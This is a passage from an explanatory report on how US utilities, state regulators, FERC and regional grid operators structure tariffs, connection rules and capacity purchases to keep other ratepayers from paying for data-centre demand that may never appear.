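Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had inquiries from about 50 customers for 30 GW (Tomich 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The tariff gave them 45 days to request a study and pay the fee. In February 2026 the utility reported the results to the commission, and New Project Media published the figures.

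| Stage | Capacity | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries before the tariff | more than 30,000 MW | |
| Paid for a study (36 sites) | 13,023 MW | 43% |
| Signed a contract | 5,642 MW | 43% |

More than half of the capacity disappeared as soon as applicants had to pay a fee, which is good evidence that many inquiries were speculative. The second drop is harder to interpret. Some developers may not have been able to raise the collateral, and others may have found better terms in another state or decided to generate their own power. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from a think tank that campaigns for free markets, argues that the tariff risks driving investment out of Ohio. The smaller pipeline is equally consistent with this explanation and the utility's.

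The figures can also be used to check how utilities forecast. In September 2025, AEP multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by the tariff's 85% minimum and gave PJM a figure of 11.1 GW (AEP, 2025). The same calculation on the contracts that customers signed gives 4.8 GW. Applying PJM's default probability of 50% to projects that had paid for a study would have given a much closer estimate, though a signed contract does not guarantee a working data centre.

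AEP Ohio has 17,861 MW of data centres under contract. Customers signed for about two-thirds of that (12,219 MW) before the tariff took effect, so the tariff's protections probably do not apply to most of the expected growth. Manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. They argue that the utility gave regulators no concrete evidence for its 30,000 MW figure and should not be able to single out one industry, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

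### Virginia and Texas

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its main utility, Dominion, owns power stations as well as wires. In November 2025 the state commission created a separate class for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more that use power steadily. From January 2027 they must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of their generation capacity. Unlike AEP Ohio's tariff, these terms cover generation costs, but a data centre that never opened would still leave others to pay 40% of the cost of its share of the power stations.

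Texas relies more on screening connection requests and on the power to cut off large customers. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could replace the current one. Large customers that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency before it cuts off homes.

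Texas has less need for long contracts because private companies build its power stations at their own risk, but its customers are more exposed to the cost of new transmission lines. ERCOT divides the cost of transmission according to demand during the 15 minutes of highest use in each month from June to September. A data centre that switches to its own generators for those four periods can avoid most of the charge, even if the grid built lines for it. The 2025 law ordered the state commission to review this method.

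| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest customer covered | Over 25 MW | 25 MW | 75 MW |
| Contract | 12 years | 14 years | None set |
| Minimum payment | 85% of network capacity | 85% of network, 60% of generation | None set |
| Cuts in an emergency | Not part of the tariff | Not part of the class terms | Required for new customers |

### Customers that bring their own power

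When a data centre has its own power plant, other customers have fewer new plants to pay for. If the data centre company fails, the plant's owner and lenders take the loss. But other customers can still bear some costs if the campus also has a grid connection. Suppose a 300 MW campus runs on a 300 MW gas plant next door. It draws nothing from the grid until the plant breaks down, and then the grid must supply 300 MW at once. If the campus pays only for what it normally draws, other customers are paying for its backup.

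In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered PJM to offer new services for data centres on the same site as a generator, as described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). Under one of them, a customer reserves and pays for a fixed amount of grid power, such as 50 MW, and installs equipment that stops it from drawing more. The grid does not have to prepare for the rest of the customer's demand.

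PJM also tried to push data centres towards supplying their own power by proposing to cut supply first to large customers that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### Connections that operators can cut back

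A flexible customer agrees to reduce its demand when the grid is short of capacity. In return it is connected sooner, because the utility does not have to reinforce the grid to meet the customer's full demand at the peak. The utility also builds less, so there is less to pay for if the customer disappears.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that existing US power systems could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy use, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. The lower figure would cover most of the 90 GW of data-centre growth that utilities forecast by 2030. They counted generating capacity but did not model the limits of individual transmission lines, so the real potential is probably smaller. Still, the estimate suggests that a lot of new generating capacity would be unnecessary if data centres could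 stop for the equivalent of about a day a year.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, already has a non-firm transmission service for large loads. FERC approved it in June 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*).

PJM's proposed version requires customers to cut demand within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). These terms are strict, and most companies that have promised their own customers uninterrupted computing would need batteries or generators on site to meet them. The protection ends if a flexible customer later asks for a full connection, because the utility then has to build what it had avoided.

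### The federal orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators (PJM, MISO, SPP and those of California, New York and New England) to justify their rules for large customers or change them. The orders do not cover ERCOT, which is mostly outside federal control. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large load as a new customer of 50 MW or more at a single site.

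FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules did too little to protect other customers from the cost of lines that utilities build for projects that never open or that draw less power than expected. It proposed a standard cost recovery agreement, summarised in Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). The customer would promise a minimum payment tied to the megawatts it requested and back the promise with collateral. It would also pay a non-refundable fee, meet stricter requirements at each stage and disclose similar requests elsewhere.

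FERC sets the transmission rates that utilities pay, but each state decides how its utilities divide those costs among homes, shops and data centres. FERC therefore wants PJM to publish what each large customer's upgrades cost, so that states can charge the right customer. Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order does not settle how PJM should allocate the cost of those upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

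The commission extended its August deadline, and all six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19. Most of the terms below come from Gayed, and New England's fees come from Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026).

| Grid operator | Some of the proposed terms |
|---|---|
| New England | $50,000 fee and $150,000 study deposit; flexible customers cut back when the price exceeds $250 per MWh |
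| New York | Flexible customers cut back at $200 per MWh |
| MISO | $250,000 non-refundable fee; customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds; flexible customers cut back at $100 per MWh |
| SPP | Region pays at most $500,000 per MW or $25 million towards upgrades, whichever is less; flexible customers cut back at $25 per MWh |
| PJM | One-year joint study of new plants and large customers; financial commitments due earlier |

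MISO's and SPP's rules would change the $500 million example most. SPP's limit is $25 million for any customer of 50 MW or more, so the data centre would have to cover the other $475 million. The prices at which flexible customers are cut back vary so much that the services are hardly comparable. SPP's price limit of $25 per MWh is an ordinary price for wholesale power, so if it works like New England's, SPP's flexible customers could lose supply often.

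PJM's plan would cut the time a study takes from two years to one, according to PJM (2026). FERC had thought 60 to 90 days was enough to study a large customer, although PJM would study new power plants in the same round. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. New England's process would start in June 2027. Until then, most of the protection comes from the states and contracts that utilities have already signed.

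### Paying before anything is built

A high forecast can raise bills years before a utility builds a line. PJM's capacity auction pays every selected generator the same price, including plants that have been running for decades, so when the forecast rises and supply is short, the price goes up for all of them.

Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW of capacity and the auction price is $100 per megawatt-day, so they pay $3.65 billion a year. PJM then adds 3,000 MW of expected data centres to the forecast, and the price rises to $150. Existing customers now pay $5.48 billion, $1.83 billion more, while the data centres pay $164 million. If the data centres never open, existing customers pay that share too. PJM can resell capacity it does not need, but often for less than it paid. The extra money goes mostly to the owners of existing plants.

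The capacity price in most of PJM rose from $29 per megawatt-day to $270 in the 2024 auction. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the $47 billion cost of that auction and the next two to data centres, including some that did not yet exist. Plant closures and new rules that gave many plants less credit for reliability also raised prices. The monitor calculated this share by estimating what the auctions would have cost without data centres, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of projects that may never open.

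No minimum payment or exit fee in a utility's tariff would return this money. Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*, reports that Exelon asked FERC in November 2026 to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the year it covers. With such an auction, PJM would have a better forecast but less time to attract new plants.

### PJM's emergency purchase

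PJM's July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of its target for the year starting in June 2028. To fill the gap, PJM plans a one-time purchase from new power sources, called the reliability backstop. Contracts would last up to 15 years, giving builders much more certainty than a one-year auction price.

PJM (2026) set an average price limit of $555 per megawatt-day. That is 84% of the $658 that a new gas plant would need in the earlier calculation, so its owner would have to earn the rest by selling electricity. At the limit, 6,831 MW would cost:

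6,831 × $555 × 365 = $1.38 billion a year, or $20.8 billion over 15 years

FERC accepted most of the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about who would pay. In October PJM filed a revised version, with bidding from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and results on May 10. The revision would divide the cost according to the growth in large customers' demand between the actual peak of summer 2026 and the forecast for 2028–29. PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in each zone. These companies would have to post collateral and would still owe their share if they left PJM.

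The forecast therefore determines who pays as well as how much PJM buys. If a zone's forecast includes a data centre that never opens, the zone could be left with a share of a 15-year bill. That gives utilities a reason to report fewer data centres, the opposite of their incentive when a high forecast justifies new lines. The cuts utilities made to their forecasts this year may be realistic or an attempt to avoid the charge. If PJM needs only the 630 MW that Jefferies suggested, the purchase would cost $1.9 billion over 15 years at the price limit.

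PJM acknowledged in August that its backstop auction plan depends on states protecting their own customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM bills suppliers, and only state rules can make a supplier pass the cost to a data centre instead of spreading it over every household. In a filing, the Department of Energy urged PJM to track which projects developers delay, shrink or cancel, so that the customers responsible pay the cost (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

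States can sign long contracts themselves, but they risk locking in a high price, as California did in 2001.

### Do existing customers gain or lose?

In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory cases and argued that utilities shift costs to the public. They attribute this to discounted contracts that regulators approve with little scrutiny, and to the gap between federal and state authority over transmission. Utilities compete for data centres because serving them justifies new investment, and they can recover the discounts from customers who have no choice of supplier. Because many contracts are confidential, Martin and Peskoe could show how costs might shift but could not measure how much had shifted.

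The consultancy E3 reached a more favourable conclusion in *Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study that Amazon paid for. It compared what Amazon's data centres pay four utilities with the cost of serving them, and found that the payments cover that cost. It estimated that a typical 100 MW data centre would pay about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025. Amazon had an interest in the result, but a new customer does help to pay for the existing network.

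Both can be right. Suppose a utility's network costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 MW of demand, so customers pay $100,000 a year per megawatt. The utility then expects a 1,000 MW data centre to connect.

| What happens | Yearly cost | Price per MW | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens, and upgrades cost $60 million a year | $1,060 million | $96,400 | Save $36 million |
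| It opens, and upgrades cost $200 million a year | $1,200 million | $109,100 | Pay $91 million more |
| Upgrades cost $60 million a year, but it never opens | $1,060 million | $106,000 | Pay $60 million more |

When upgrades are cheap, existing customers gain on average only if the data centre has more than a 62% chance of opening. E3's calculation applies to data centres that open and run, so it is a poor guide for a utility that builds for projects with a 50% chance of opening, unless contracts make the data centre customer pay whether or not it opens.

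Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. That supports E3, but many of those states had spare capacity. New plants are now much more expensive, so new customers are more likely to raise the average price. Virginia's legislative audit commission, which has no stake in the outcome, concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share under existing rates. It also projected that data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, after inflation.

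The clearest losses so far have been in PJM's capacity market, where a data centre raises the price that everyone else pays. Comparing the data centre's bill with the cost of serving it would miss these losses, as would price data from before 2025.

### What contracts cannot cover

A contract protects the utility only if the company that signed it can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each data center campus, so a wealthy parent company may owe nothing unless the utility required a guarantee. The four biggest cloud companies could probably pay an exit fee even in a slump, but a first-time developer whose only tenant has left could not. A slump would also hit many customers at once and make it harder for the utility to replace them.

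Courts can also undo contracts, as they did with those for the abandoned reactors in Washington State. A state that wants to keep a large employer may agree to reduce the employer's minimum payments.

Plants also last longer than the contracts that justified them. Meta's contract with Entergy in Louisiana lasts 15 years, while a gas plant can run for 40. If a utility recovers the cost of a $1 billion plant evenly over 40 years, $625 million remains when a 15-year contract ends. In Louisiana, the utility's other customers would pay most of that. Under PJM's backstop, the plant's private owner would bear the risk and would probably ask for a higher price. A plant that loses its original customer can still be useful if demand has grown elsewhere, as gas plants that sat idle in 2005 were ten years later.
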